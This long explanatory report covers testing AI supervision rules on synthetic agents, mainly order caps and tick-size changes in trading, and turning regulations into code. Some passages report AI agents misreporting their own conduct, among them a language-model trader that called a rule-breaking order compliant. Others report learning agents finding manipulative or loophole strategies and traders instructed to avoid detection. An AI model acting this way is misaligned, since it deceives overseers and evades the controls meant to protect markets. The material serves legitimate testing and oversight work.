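# Testing AI supervision rules on synthetic agents before regulators deploy them

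## What a supervision rule is and how it can be tested before use

A supervision rule for artificial intelligence states a condition on an AI system's behaviour, the evidence that shows a breach, and the response to a breach. Regulators write such rules for whole industries, firms write them for their own systems, and vendors build them into the software they sell. A rule may miss the conduct it is meant to catch, or stop harmless conduct along with the harmful, and either fault does less harm if it is found before the rule takes effect. One way to find such faults is to have synthetic agents act under the rule in a test environment. A synthetic agent is a software participant that represents a firm, a person or a deployed AI system. A test environment is an isolated setting, usually a simulation, where nothing the agents do affects real customers or markets.

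Most of the developed examples come from finance, where trading software already records every order. A method that works on share orders may not work on medical advice or hiring decisions, where a breach is harder to define and count.

### One rule, taken apart

Suppose a firm lets an AI agent trade shares under the rule that it must not leave large orders in the market. An order that isn't matched immediately rests in the order book, the exchange's list of open offers to buy and sell, until another trader accepts it or the agent withdraws it. Other traders watch the book, so a large resting order can move the price before any of its shares are traded.

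Nobody can test the rule in that form, because it gives no number for "large" and no consequence for an agent that ignores it. A testable version, with invented figures, might set the condition that no resting order exceeds 1,000 shares. The evidence would be the order log, which records the agent's identifier and each order's time, size and status. In response, the trading system would reject any order over the limit, and after three rejections in a day, a named member of the risk staff would suspend the agent and review the log.

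Writing the rule out this way also shows that the loose wording didn't specify whether the limit applies to each order or to the agent's total. As written, the rule allows an agent to have ten resting orders of 1,000 shares each, for a total of 10,000 shares in the book. If the firm meant to limit the total, the condition has to add up all the agent's open orders, and the evidence has to include cancellations and partial trades, since each changes the sum.

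US bank regulators have been asking banks similarly structured questions, according to unnamed sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The regulators want to know what limits a bank places on its AI agents, whether it can track and audit their decisions, and how it would shut them down.

### Gates and detectors

A gate checks an action before it takes effect and can block it. A detector inspects records of actions afterwards and raises an alert. The order cap works well as a gate because the check needs only the order itself, plus the agent's other open orders if the cap is on the total. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to block uncommonly large orders before they enter the order book, and to limit the price, the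 value and the number of messages. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* sets out a separate maximum-size check that trading venues run.

Other breaches appear only in a pattern. Spoofing, for instance, means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about demand. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated trading environment with a companion set of artificial surveillance records, gives an example in which one trader cancels seven large orders within a stretch of nine records. The only two orders that trade are for 49 and 52 shares. Each of the seven cancelled orders might pass a size gate, so finding the breach requires a detector that examines the whole stretch.

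The European Commission requires firms to use detectors that automatically monitor every order they submit. Alerts must be ready by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if people do part of the work. Firms must also review the system each year for false alerts and missed breaches. A separate real-time monitor must raise alerts within five seconds, which is still after the event.

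A mistaken gate blocks a legitimate order immediately, while a mistaken detector wastes an analyst's time or lets harm happen before anyone acts. The European Commission clearly expected gates to make mistakes, because a firm may override one for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, once the risk function has verified the case and a designated person has authorised it. The override is part of the rule's response, so a test that omits it tests a stricter rule than the one the firm will run.

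### Who plays the trader

A scripted agent follows fixed instructions. To test the cap, it might send orders for 999, 1,000 and 1,001 shares, and only the last should breach it. Because the tester wrote the breach into the script, the right answer is known in advance. This answer is called the reference label, and the tester scores a detector's output against it. Luo and colleagues generated their surveillance records this way, from templates that fix the actors, timing, random noise and label. Scripts take few resources and are exactly repeatable, but they reveal only the faults their author thought of.

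A learning agent works by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward such as trading profit, and learns to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. If a rule caps the size of single orders and splitting one big order into ten small ones increases profit, the agent may well learn to do so without being told, and the tester will have found the loophole before a real trader does. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, a proposal to write supervision rules as replaceable software modules, warn that learning agents in market simulations can learn manipulative or collusive strategies. This is a governance risk, as they say, but it is also the best reason to use such agents in tests. However, a learning agent exploits flaws in the simulation as readily as flaws in the rule, so some of the strategies it finds will work only in a simplified market.

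A language-model agent receives the rule in words, together with a goal and some market data, and responds with an order. It can therefore reveal faults in the wording, such as a cap that one model applies to each order and another to the total. It can also show what happens when the goal conflicts with the rule. Luo and colleagues gave their traders one of three objectives: good returns within the rules, maximum profit, or profit while avoiding detection. However, the result applies only to the model, version and prompt tested, so a tester who changes any of these has to run the test again.

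### What to count

A test should measure both the share of breaches a rule catches and the number of false alerts, which are alerts on conduct that broke no rule. Researchers often combine the two into a single score from 0 to 1 called F1, the harmonic mean of the share of breaches caught and the share of alerts that are correct.

These scores depend heavily on how common breaches are in the test. The surveillance panel that Luo and colleagues built has 900 marked records, half of them breaches, which is a sensible design for comparing detectors. Real trading will have far fewer. Take an imaginary detector that catches 90% of breaches and raises a false alert on 1% of harmless records, and put it first on a panel of that make-up and then on a day's trading with 10,000 orders and 50 breaches:

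| | Balanced panel | Trading day |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless records | 450 | 9,950 |
| Breaches caught | 405 | 45 |
| False alerts | about 5 | about 100 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 99% | 31% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Both columns use the same detector, but on the trading day more than two in three alerts are false. The compliance staff who read them may reasonably start to skim.

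The remaining measure is the burden on legitimate activity: good orders that a gate blocks or delays, staff hours spent on false alerts, and trades that agents stop attempting. The last is easy to overlook because an agent that submits no orders breaks no rules, and Luo and colleagues caution that a low rate of rejected orders can accompany limited activity. Cutting the cap from 1,000 shares to 100 would presumably stop more harmful orders, but also a great many ordinary ones. A test can estimate both numbers, but someone still has to decide how many ordinary orders it is acceptable to block for each harmful one stopped.

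### Two things called a sandbox

"Sandbox" has two meanings in this field, and confusing them leads people to claim too much. In software, it means a test environment like the one described above. A regulatory sandbox is a legal scheme in which real firms try real products under a regulator's supervision for a limited time, often with some rules relaxed. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* calls the technical kind "operational" and adds a hybrid class that combines supervision with computing facilities.

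The labels overlap in practice. The OECD discusses Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox among regulatory sandboxes, although it largely offers technical testing by specialists. In the pilot that preceded it, a chatbot handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when testers wrote to it in Mandarin.

Test settings differ importantly in the kind of evidence they produce. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, set out what various settings can and cannot support. A simulator allows repeatable, low-risk exploration, but it cannot establish real-world validity without calibration and evidence of transfer, the degree to which a result holds in the real setting. A regulatory sandbox helps the regulator learn and documents a supervised trial, but it does not technically validate the product. They would allow a claim about deployment to be only as strong as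 the weakest piece of evidence it needs. For the order cap, a thousand simulated runs without a failure may prove that the gate always blocks an order for 1,001 shares, but they are poor evidence of how human traders will behave once the large orders are gone.

### Testing from the written rule to the log

An end-to-end test covers every step from the written rule to the logged record, including the agent's action, the control's verdict and the human response. Testing the parts separately is easier but misses failures that occur between them. In *ReguSim*, one trader run by the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that the share price had risen 15.4%, well above the 10% daily limit in its instructions. It then submitted a sale at that price and described the order as compliant, but the gate refused it. The model would have passed a quiz on the rules, and a check of completed trades would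 have found nothing wrong. Luo and colleagues could see the failure because they record the stated reasoning, the attempted action, the enforcement and the monitor's evidence separately.

Their monitors are language models, so the human response, which matters a good deal in a working firm, is missing. The European Commission has surveillance staff pass doubtful trading to the compliance function, which assesses it and may report it to the authorities. A full test of the order cap would give real alerts to human reviewers and measure how long they take and how often they decide correctly. It would then check whether someone who was absent can work out from the log what happened. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners similar considerations in November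 2026. They include records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions, and procedures to suspend a system or reverse what it did.

### From simulation to full use

A rule can move into use in four stages, each of which has something to prove before the next begins:

- Simulation: synthetic agents act under the rule in a test environment.
- Shadow running: the rule runs on live data and records its verdicts, and nobody acts on them.
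- Pilot: the rule has real effect on a limited group for a limited time, with a comparison group where possible.
- Production oversight: the rule has full effect on everyone it covers, and someone continues to monitor the rule itself.

European law already requires something like this sequence for trading algorithms. The European Commission requires firms to test them in an environment separate from the live one and, before deployment, to set limits on the number of instruments, the size and number of orders, the positions and the venues. The testing requirements for controls are less extensive. Firms must stress-test them each year, using twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months, and must review their detectors. These exercises show whether a control works under load and remains well tuned, but they don't compare alternative rules, so they can't show whether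 a cap of 1,000 shares is better than a cap of 2,000.

### Why one validation is not enough

For fifteen years, US banks based their model testing on the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. It covered quantitative models that turn data into estimates, and validation meant checking that a model performed as intended. Kurshan and colleagues object that such frameworks assume static algorithms and one-time validation, whereas AI agents keep changing.

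The Federal Reserve's letter asked banks to continue validating models after they went into use and to review each one at least once a year, so "one-time" is an overstatement. The objection does hold in a narrower form, because the changes the letter told banks to monitor were mostly outside the model, in products, clients or market conditions. An AI agent can itself change between reviews when a vendor updates the underlying model or an employee edits the prompt, and it may give different answers to the same input even when nobody has changed anything. If the trading agent stayed within the order cap in January and the vendor replaced its model in February, the January result is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in March.

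On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which sets no enforceable standards and which they consider most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Models are still generally validated before first use and monitored afterwards, but the timing and frequency of validation now vary with the model. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and changing quickly. It also excludes deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. For the order cap, the guidance therefore seems to cover only a detector built on statistics, and to exclude both the AI agent and the simple gate that restrains it.

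The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued the same day, announced a coming request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In November, the OCC issued a framework for examiners that addresses agents directly but places no new requirements on banks. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the OCC recognises that validating a system once may be insufficient if its outputs vary or its behaviour shifts with updates, prompts or changes by third parties. Steptoe also notes that changing an agent's permissions can change its risk even when the underlying model stays the same.

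In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's markets regulator, published a non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading. The law firm Macfarlanes notes that the trading rules themselves never mention AI, but that ESMA expects firms to consider its influence in their annual self-assessments. Under the rules, the European Commission also requires further testing whenever a trading system changes substantially, which suits AI agents better than a yearly schedule. Firms still have to decide whether a vendor's update to a language model counts as a substantial change, and they can only do so if the vendor tells them about it.

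## Stock-market tick sizes: a rule simulated on synthetic traders and tried in pilots

The stress tests that European law requires can't show whether one limit works better than another. Stock exchanges have faced that kind of choice for decades in setting the tick size, the smallest step by which a quoted price can change. With a one-cent tick, a trader may bid $20.01 or $20.02 for a share, but the exchange rejects a bid of $20.015. The tick size is therefore a nearly perfect gate, since a computer can check a price against it without error. Predicting how traders will respond to a larger or smaller tick is harder.

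Researchers working with Nasdaq, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Tokyo Stock Exchange all simulated tick-size changes on synthetic traders, and in each case the real tick size also changed. Tick sizes are therefore the longest-documented case in which anyone can check such forecasts against a real market. The rule governs human traders as well as software, and the synthetic traders were far simpler than today's AI agents, so the results are more relevant to simulation as a method than to AI.

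### Why a small step matters

Most stocks have market makers, dealers who continuously offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price is the spread, which other traders pay to market makers. The spread can't be narrower than one tick, so a large tick guarantees market makers a minimum margin.

A large tick also protects traders whose orders are already in the book. Suppose a dealer is bidding $20 for a stock. If the tick is a sixteenth of a dollar, a rival who wants to buy first has to bid $20.0625, over six cents more per share. With a one-cent tick, the rival can bid $20.01. Dealers who are often outbid this way may quote for fewer shares or at worse prices. A smaller tick therefore allows a narrower spread but weakens the incentive to quote one, and it isn't obvious which effect will be larger.

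US stocks long traded in eighths of a dollar, then briefly in sixteenths, and from 2001 in cents (Rosenblatt Securities, *Assessment of the Plan to Implement a Tick Size Pilot Program*, 2018). The switch to cents is known as decimalisation.

### Nasdaq tries out pennies on a computer

From about 1998 to 2001, BiosGroup built a simulated Nasdaq to find out what decimalisation would do. Alexander Outkin, one of its builders, describes the model in *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market*. It has a single stock, whose true value follows a random path. Investors receive a noisy reading of that value. Some trade when the price departs from their reading, while others mainly follow recent price movements. Market makers see the flow of investors' orders, so they generally know more than any one investor, and they have to set their buying and selling prices to make a profit. The simulated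 exchange applied Nasdaq's order-handling rules and included electronic trading venues. The team could change the tick size while leaving everything else the same.

Some of the synthetic traders followed scripts, while others learned. Certain market makers used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which the software estimates the reward for each action in each situation. When a trader went bankrupt, an evolutionary procedure chose a new strategy to replace it. The team wanted strategies that real traders hadn't discovered yet. That seems right for testing a rule change, since a strategy that loses money with one tick size may make money with another.

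The team calibrated the model by first matching its overall distributions of trade sizes, volumes and prices to the real ones. It then matched individual behaviour, using a Nasdaq audit trail that identified the market maker behind each trade. Outkin puts the precision of this match at 60% to 70% for some fairly simple strategies. Few testers could repeat this second step because such data are rarely available. The match also covers only how dealers behaved under the old tick size.

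One advantage of the simulation over a real market was that its builders knew the stock's true value. They could therefore measure price discovery, the process by which trading moves a price towards that value, by taking the standard deviation of the gap between the two. In the retrospective talk *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction*, Outkin (2019) reports that smaller ticks made price discovery worse as "parasitic" traders did more damage. These traders outbid the best price by a single tick and contribute little liquidity.

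The project made six main predictions. Outkin later compared them with what happened, relying heavily on a 2001 study by Nasdaq's own economists:

| Prediction for the one-cent tick | Outkin's evidence afterwards | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Worse price discovery | Strong but indirect | Nobody can observe a real stock's true value |
| More volume, possibly by 15% to 600% | Absent from his list of confirmed predictions | The range is too wide to plan with |
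| Ambiguous effects on investors' wealth | Strong signs that some types of investor didn't benefit | Almost any outcome would fit |
| Abrupt shifts in market makers' strategies | Unambiguous support | The team had already seen such a shift in data from the 1997 tick cut |
| Spreads cluster more often at certain values | Significant clustering of quotes | Quotes are not the same as spreads |
| Parasitic strategies become more effective | More stepping in front of customers' orders | Shows more activity, not more profit |

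In his 2019 talk, Outkin said that five of the six predictions had come true. The exception was presumably the one about volume. That is a good result, but he was judging his own predictions, and none of the five was numerical. The prediction about parasitic strategies seems the most impressive, because it described a specific behaviour and gave a reason for it, and Nasdaq's economists later reported something very similar.

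There is less outside evidence. *A Tale of Two Consequences* (2016), a study of Tokyo's ticks, cites research that found narrower spreads but no definite increase in trading volume after an earlier cut there in 1998. *Get Real* (2019), a paper on the realism of simulated markets, reports a result from the Nasdaq team that isn't among the six predictions. A smaller tick widened spreads under some mixtures of traders, which was surprising because earlier experience pointed the other way. Loistl et al. (2004) note that studies of Nasdaq's 1997 move from eighths to sixteenths found a significant fall in quoted spreads, though new order-handling rules arrived the same year and the size of the fall remained in dispute.

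Takanobu Mizuta (2019) argues in *An agent-based model for designing a financial market that works well* that the Nasdaq model had too many parameters and concentrated on which investors earned more, so its builders couldn't say what a good tick size would be. The complaint about parameters is partly fair, because a model with enough adjustable settings can produce nearly any result, and an outsider can't easily tell which setting was responsible. But a simpler model might have left out the parasitic traders, who turned out to matter.

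### The US pilot and its five-cent tick

Some people in the industry blamed decimalisation for a slump in small companies' stock-market listings. They argued that narrow spreads had cut the profits that once paid brokers to trade and research small stocks. In 2012, SEC staff reported to Congress that too much else had changed to blame any one cause. Many in Congress still wanted a trial of wider ticks, and in June 2014 the SEC told the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator to design one. The SEC's *Order Approving the National Market System Plan* (2015) cites uncertainty about the outcome as a reason to test the change in the real market.

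The pilot began on 3 October 2016 and was due to last two years. According to Rosenblatt Securities, it covered companies worth $3 billion or less, with a share price of at least $2 and an average daily volume of no more than a million shares. That left 2,399 stocks. The exchanges sorted them into low, medium and high thirds by company value, share price and trading volume, which gave 27 categories, and merged the nearly empty ones to leave 21. They then drew stocks at random from each category in proportion to its size. This procedure, called stratified random assignment, makes it unlikely that one group ends up with all the cheap or rarely traded stocks.

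Each of three test groups received 400 stocks, and the remaining 1,199 stayed at one cent as a control group. The rules became stricter from group to group:

- Group 1 had to quote prices in five-cent steps, but trades could still take place at finer prices.
- Group 2 had to quote and trade in five-cent steps, with exceptions such as trades at the midpoint of the spread and small improvements for retail customers.
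- Group 3 added a "trade-at" rule, which generally stopped a venue from matching the best displayed price unless it was displaying that price itself.

This overlap lets researchers separate the effects of the rules. For example, comparing group 2 with group 1 isolates the effect of restricting trade prices. The test and control groups became slightly less comparable over time. By the end of 2017, 47 test stocks and no control stocks had left the pilot because their price fell below $1.

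Rindi and Werner (2017), in *U.S. Tick Size Pilot*, compared eight weeks of trading before the tick-size change with eight weeks after it. Their difference-in-differences method subtracts the change in the control stocks from the change in the test stocks, so that anything affecting the whole market cancels out. The table gives their estimates for the five-cent quoting rule, with the control stocks' changes in the last column. The effective spread is based on actual trade prices, and depth is the number of shares on offer at the best prices.

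| | All test stocks | Spread of 5 cents or less before | Spread of 10 cents or more before | Control stocks' own change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread | +1.45 cents (17%) | +3.19 cents (112%) | −2.60 cents (12%) | +1.77 cents (21%) |
| Effective spread | +1.75 cents (46%) | +2.31 cents (128%) | Hardly any | +0.53 cents (13%) |
| Depth | +2,176 shares (275%) | +3,450 shares (326%) | +456 shares (82%) | +163 shares (20%) |

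The cost of a small order that trades immediately therefore rose by almost half. Large investors may have done better, since they could buy more shares at the best price without splitting their orders. The average trade did grow by 9%. Volume in the test stocks didn't change significantly relative to the control stocks. Nearly all of the effect on spreads and depth came from the quoting rule that all three groups shared, and the restrictions on trade prices and venues added little.

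The averages combine opposite results for different stocks. About half the test stocks had spreads of five cents or less before the pilot, and the five-cent tick widened many of those spreads. About a quarter had spreads of ten cents or more, so the new minimum didn't constrain them, and their quoted spreads narrowed. A later reanalysis by the SEC economists Barardehi, Dixon and colleagues similarly found that a wider tick hurt stocks with narrow spreads and helped those with very wide ones.

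This makes the odd Nasdaq result somewhat more plausible. If a larger tick can narrow the spread of a thinly traded stock, a smaller tick can presumably widen it. The pilot also indirectly supports the prediction about price discovery. Rindi and Werner found that prices moved more in response to trades under the larger tick, which they treat as a sign of faster price discovery. However, the pilot covered small companies and took place fifteen years later, in a market that had changed a great deal.

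Market makers' estimated rewards rose by around 40%, and regulatory data indicated that their actual profits rose too. *Subsidizing Liquidity with Wider Ticks*, a study of who gained from the pilot, quotes the SEC's hope that higher profits would produce a healthier market in small stocks and, in time, more listings. The pilot confirmed that wider ticks raised profits, but two years of trading data on companies that had already listed could hardly show whether more companies would list. A commentary in Markets Media's *Lessons from the Tick Size Pilot* called the whole exercise a "costly failure". It may well have been one as a subsidy for small companies, but it gave good evidence that a single five-cent tick for all small stocks would be a mistake.

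### The control stocks changed too

The last column of the table is a problem for the experiment because the control stocks' spreads widened and their depth increased, even though their tick size stayed the same. Rindi and Werner suggest that market makers moved their business to the more profitable test stocks, which left less competition in the control stocks. They acknowledge that a change in the wider market could also explain the results.

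If Rindi and Werner are right, the pilot gives a misleading forecast of the full rule's effects. Market makers could crowd into 1,200 stocks because another 1,199 were less profitable. With a five-cent tick on every stock, they would have had no such reason to move. Rindi and Werner therefore expect a market-wide rule to widen spreads more, and deepen the order book less, than the pilot did. The same risk arises whenever a pilot applies a rule to only some of the competitors in a market.

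### The SEC staff model arrived late

Charles Collver, a member of the SEC's staff, built an agent-based model of the same change, from a one-cent tick to a five-cent tick. His traders have "zero intelligence": they place and cancel orders at random, at rates the programmer sets. Unlike the language-model traders in ReguSim, they have no goal and can't reason about the rule. The code page, *A Zero-Intelligence Agent-Based Model of a Modern Limit Order Market*, gives default settings of 50 traders who take prices already on offer, 38 who leave orders in the book and one market maker, over 100,000 time steps. Users can also add a "penny jumper", a trader who slightly betters the best price, much as Nasdaq's parasites did.

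Traders this simple are useful because they can't adapt, so if spreads or profits change when the tick size does, the cause must be the mechanics of the order book. Anyone can also repeat the runs exactly, since the code fixes the random numbers. With the model, the SEC got figures for quoted spreads and for market makers' profits and share of trading without disturbing a real market. Collver puts at least as much weight on the process of building the model, which he says can help policymakers ask better questions before they implement a policy.

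Collver first released the model in July 2017, more than two years after the SEC had approved the pilot and nine months after the tick had changed. The model could help people interpret the pilot, but it came too late to influence the choice of five cents or the design of the groups.

An earlier version would probably have helped less than one might hope. The model has a single order book, so its market maker cannot move to another stock, and no setting could have revealed the problem with the control group. It might have shown that narrow-spread and wide-spread stocks react differently, but Werner and colleagues had already derived that in 2015 from a mathematical model of traders choosing between order types, without simulating a crowd of traders. The pilot's results largely matched their predictions on spreads and depth.

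### Tokyo's cuts in phases

The Tokyo Stock Exchange reduced tick sizes for 100 large, heavily traded stocks in two phases. In January 2014 it cut them for shares priced above ¥3,000, and in July it introduced ticks of ¥0.1 and ¥0.5 for shares below ¥5,000. It planned a third phase for September 2015 to correct the new tick sizes based on the results.

Mizuta and colleagues published a simulation on 30 January 2013, almost a year before the first tick-size cut, in the working paper series of the Japan Exchange Group, the exchange's parent company. In their model, 1,000 traders choose between two exchanges that differ only in tick size and initial market share. Each trader forecasts the price from a mixture of the stock's underlying value, its recent trend and random noise. An order that can trade immediately goes to the exchange with the better price, and the model divides other orders according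 to the exchanges' existing market shares.

The larger exchange starts with 90% of trading. If its tick is 0.05% of the stock's price and its rival's is 0.01%, its share falls to 6% after 500 simulated days. If its tick is 0.01% and the rival's is 0.001%, it keeps 77%, even though the rival's tick is ten times finer. The threshold is the stock's ordinary short-term movement, about 0.05% in the model. A tick above that threshold hides price changes that the rival can display. When the larger exchange's tick is already below it, the rival gains little from a finer one.

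After the January cut, Global Trading's *Changing Tick Sizes In Japan* (2014) reported that trading in about 30 of the affected stocks was returning to the Tokyo exchange from rival venues, as the model implied. But the model didn't match the size of the effect. Just before the July cut, shares in the bank Mizuho traded near ¥200 with a tick of ¥1, or about 0.5% of the price. In the simulation, an exchange with a tick a fifth of that size loses all its trading to a rival with a smaller tick, yet Tokyo was still the main market. Mizuta wouldn't regard this as a failure, because he builds such models to find possible mechanisms and relies on other methods to establish whether the results will occur.

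The most precise forecasts used no synthetic traders. Huang, Lehalle and Rosenbaum (2015), in *How to predict the consequences of a tick value change*, tested a formula based on how a stock's price moves from trade to trade. They count the one-tick moves that continue in the direction of the previous move and those that reverse it, then divide the first count by twice the second. The result, η, is close to 0 when the price merely bounces between the buying and selling prices, a sign that the tick is too large. It is close to 0.5 when the tick suits the stock. If the tick changes from $\alpha_0$ to $\alpha_1$, the formula gives the new value as

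$$\eta_1 \approx (\eta_0 + 0.1)\sqrt{\alpha_0/\alpha_1} - 0.1$$

The average cost of trading one share immediately is the tick multiplied by (0.5 − η). For the camera maker Canon, η was 0.06 before the January cut reduced its tick from ¥5 to ¥1. The formula for η predicted a rise to 0.26 after the cut, and the actual value was 0.23. The cost therefore fell from about ¥2.20 to ¥0.27, compared with a forecast of ¥0.24.

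The average error was under 18% for the 12 stocks that Huang and colleagues could test in the first phase, and under 17% for 48 stocks in the second. They also predicted that 16 of those 48 would end up with spreads well above one tick, and all 16 did. They published these results after both cuts, so the exchange didn't have them as a warning. The calculation used data from before each change, so it is a reasonable test of the formula, but it covers one narrow quantity and can't forecast how far a spread will widen once it exceeds a tick.

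Tokyo's results were mixed enough to justify the third phase. Atsushi Saito, then chief executive of Japan Exchange Group, reported them to the SEC in a letter about the American pilot. Spreads had narrowed, which the exchange valued at ¥99.2 billion a year in lower trading costs, but fewer shares were on offer at the best prices. Very few stocks priced between ¥3,000 and ¥5,000 had spreads below ¥1, even though their tick was now ¥0.5, so the exchange planned to return it to ¥1.

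### What the simulations could not tell regulators

The simulations were best at predicting how traders respond to incentives. If getting in front of another trader becomes cheaper, more traders will do it, and even a crude model will show this if its traders can try it. The size of the effect depends on how many traders adopt the strategy and how much money they commit. The Nasdaq team had to vary those numbers, which may be why its forecast for volume ranged from 15% to 600%. Huang and colleagues forecast trading costs much more accurately because they measured each stock separately and asked only one question about it.

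Simulations with more capable agents can still get the direction of a rule's effect wrong. *Order book regulatory impact on stock market quality* (2023) used traders that learn by reinforcement and found that, contrary to what one might expect, larger ticks did not widen the spread. In the American pilot, larger ticks did widen it on average. The paper mentions the pilot but wrongly describes it as a test of smaller rather than larger ticks, so its comparison with reality is of little use. Its result might hold for stocks with wide spreads, but a regulator who relied on it for small companies in general would have been wrong about the direction of the effect.

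During the pilot, traders also appeared to move from control stocks to test stocks. Neither the Nasdaq model nor Collver's could reproduce this, because each simulated only one stock. A programmer who already suspected the problem could easily add a second. Outkin anticipated this kind of difficulty in his talk. He lists switching to a different market among the ways traders can defeat a prediction, along with leaving the market and lobbying the people who write the rules.

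Pilots are limited too, because they produce evidence only about the rules someone tries. The American pilot compared ticks of one cent and five cents, so it can't show whether a two-cent tick would have deepened the order book at less cost. Mizuta argues for simulation on these grounds, since it can test a tick that no exchange has used while holding everything else constant. If the SEC staff model had existed in 2014, the SEC could sensibly have used it to try intermediate ticks before committing 1,200 companies' shares to a single alternative. Regulators have seldom simulated a rule before piloting it. *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* (2023), which presents a newer model of the US market, concedes that such models "have largely remained an academic novelty".

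### The US rule at the end of 2026

The SEC has since moved towards smaller ticks, adopting a half-cent tick in September 2024 for certain stocks priced at $1 or more. Gensler (2024), who chaired the SEC at the time, argued that a penny had become too wide for many stocks, since about 74% of share volume in 2023 had quoted spreads of less than 1.5 cents. In the pilot, tick size mattered most when spreads were similarly close to the tick.

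The half-cent tick has not yet taken effect. Exchanges and others challenged the 2024 changes, and a federal appeals court rejected the challenge on 14 October 2025, according to *Request for Immediate Extension of Tick Size and Access Fee Compliance Dates*, a submission from SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. The SEC still postponed compliance by a year later that month. In June 2026 it granted another year, to November 2027, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Extends Compliance Deadlines for Tick-Size and Access-Fee Rules*. Canada's regulators had planned matching ticks for shares listed in both countries but have delayed them to the same month, according to the Canadian Securities Administrators' *CSA and CIRO to delay implementation of final amendments* (2026).

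The one-cent minimum of 2001 still applies to these stocks for now, and its replacement may not be half a cent. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, reports that the SEC could propose changes to its main body of stock-trading rules in early 2027. The investment newsletter writer Gayed (2026), in *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, expects the tick size to be among them.

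## The Agentic Regulator proposal: supervision rules written as replaceable software

A tick size needs almost no translation into software because it is already a number. Most supervision rules start as paragraphs of law, with a definition in one article and an exception in another, and someone must turn them into code before a computer can check them. Kurshan and colleagues propose packaging this code in modules around an AI system, so that a firm can replace a module when the law changes without changing the system itself. They say little about how the law becomes code, but other researchers have studied that step closely.

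### From a clause to a program

*Compliance-to-Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects 361 regulations from the Beijing Stock Exchange and extracts 1,159 units, each containing a single requirement or prohibition. Experts marked up to four parts in each unit: the subject (who must comply), the condition (when the rule applies), the constraint (what the subject must or must not do) and the context, such as an exception. They also recorded 864 links between units, mostly references from one clause to another. The scheme has no separate label for the response to a breach, so it covers only part of a supervision rule.

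One example concerns bonus shares, which a company gives its shareholders for free, spreading the same profit over more shares. Article 19 of the guidelines bars a listed company from disclosing a plan for a "high" bonus issue in several situations, including when earnings per share after the issue would be below 0.2 yuan. The subject is the listed company, the condition is the low earnings figure, and the constraint is the ban on disclosing the plan. The clause also depends on Article 17, which defines a high issue as at least five new shares for every ten existing ones.

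The program written from this clause first checks whether the number of new shares per ten, n, is at least five. It then adjusts the earnings per share, E, for the larger number of shares:

$$E_{\text{after}} = E \times \frac{10}{10+n}$$

Suppose a company earns 0.28 yuan per share and plans to issue six new shares for every ten. Its earnings per share after the issue would be 0.28 × 10/16, or 0.175 yuan, so it is not allowed to disclose the plan.

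Li and colleagues gave the clause to two large language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, and both wrote faulty programs. One compared the unadjusted figure of 0.28 with the threshold, so it would have missed this breach. It also treated any 50% rise in a company's capital as a bonus issue, although a company can raise its capital by selling new shares for cash. The other program calculated what earnings would be if the company issued the minimum of five shares, whether or not it planned to issue any. For a company earning 0.28 yuan the answer is about 0.19, so the program would treat the earnings condition as met even if the company had no plan at all. (The paper's text and its figure disagree about which model made which mistakes.)

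Even the experts' reference code seems to depart from the clause. Article 19 prohibits disclosing the plan, but the code checks whether the company has issued the shares. A detector built on this code would alert after shareholders had received them. A gate that stops the announcement would need data from the draft plan instead.

In the main experiments, two much smaller models did best, Qwen3-8B at writing the code and GLM-4-9B-0414 at a key part of splitting clauses into units. Extra training on the dataset notably improved the latter skill. All these models date from 2025, and current ones would presumably do better. But a high score on this dataset wouldn't prove that a model can translate regulations unaided. In about 70% of the 307 coding tasks, the model only has to fill in one or two missing lines, and in 19% it has to write a whole program. The tasks are also variations on 68 patterns,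 with some of the numbers changed to imitate amendments to the law.

The dataset is also easier than the law, because its builders left out provisions so ambiguous that they couldn't get an expert legal opinion on them. On a sample of 180 units, the annotators' agreement was 0.866, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is high, but the trained annotators still sometimes disagreed about a rule's structure, even with the hardest cases removed.

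### Who decides what "orderly" means

The China Securities Regulatory Commission's 2024 interim measures on share sales by shareholders of listed companies combine precise and vague requirements. A shareholder with at least 5% of a company who plans to sell on an exchange must disclose the plan 15 trading days before the first sale. The shareholder may sell no more than 1% of the company's shares through ordinary exchange trading within three months. Article 6 also requires sales by large shareholders to be "rational" and "orderly".

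A program can check the first two requirements, but the programmer first has to find out, perhaps from the exchange's own rules, whether the three months are a calendar quarter or any three-month period. If they are a calendar quarter, a shareholder could sell 1% on 31 March and another 1% the next day. The limit also covers people acting together with the shareholder. When a court forces a sale, the shareholder has to disclose it within two trading days of receiving the notice, so a program that applies only the 15-day rule would raise a false alert.

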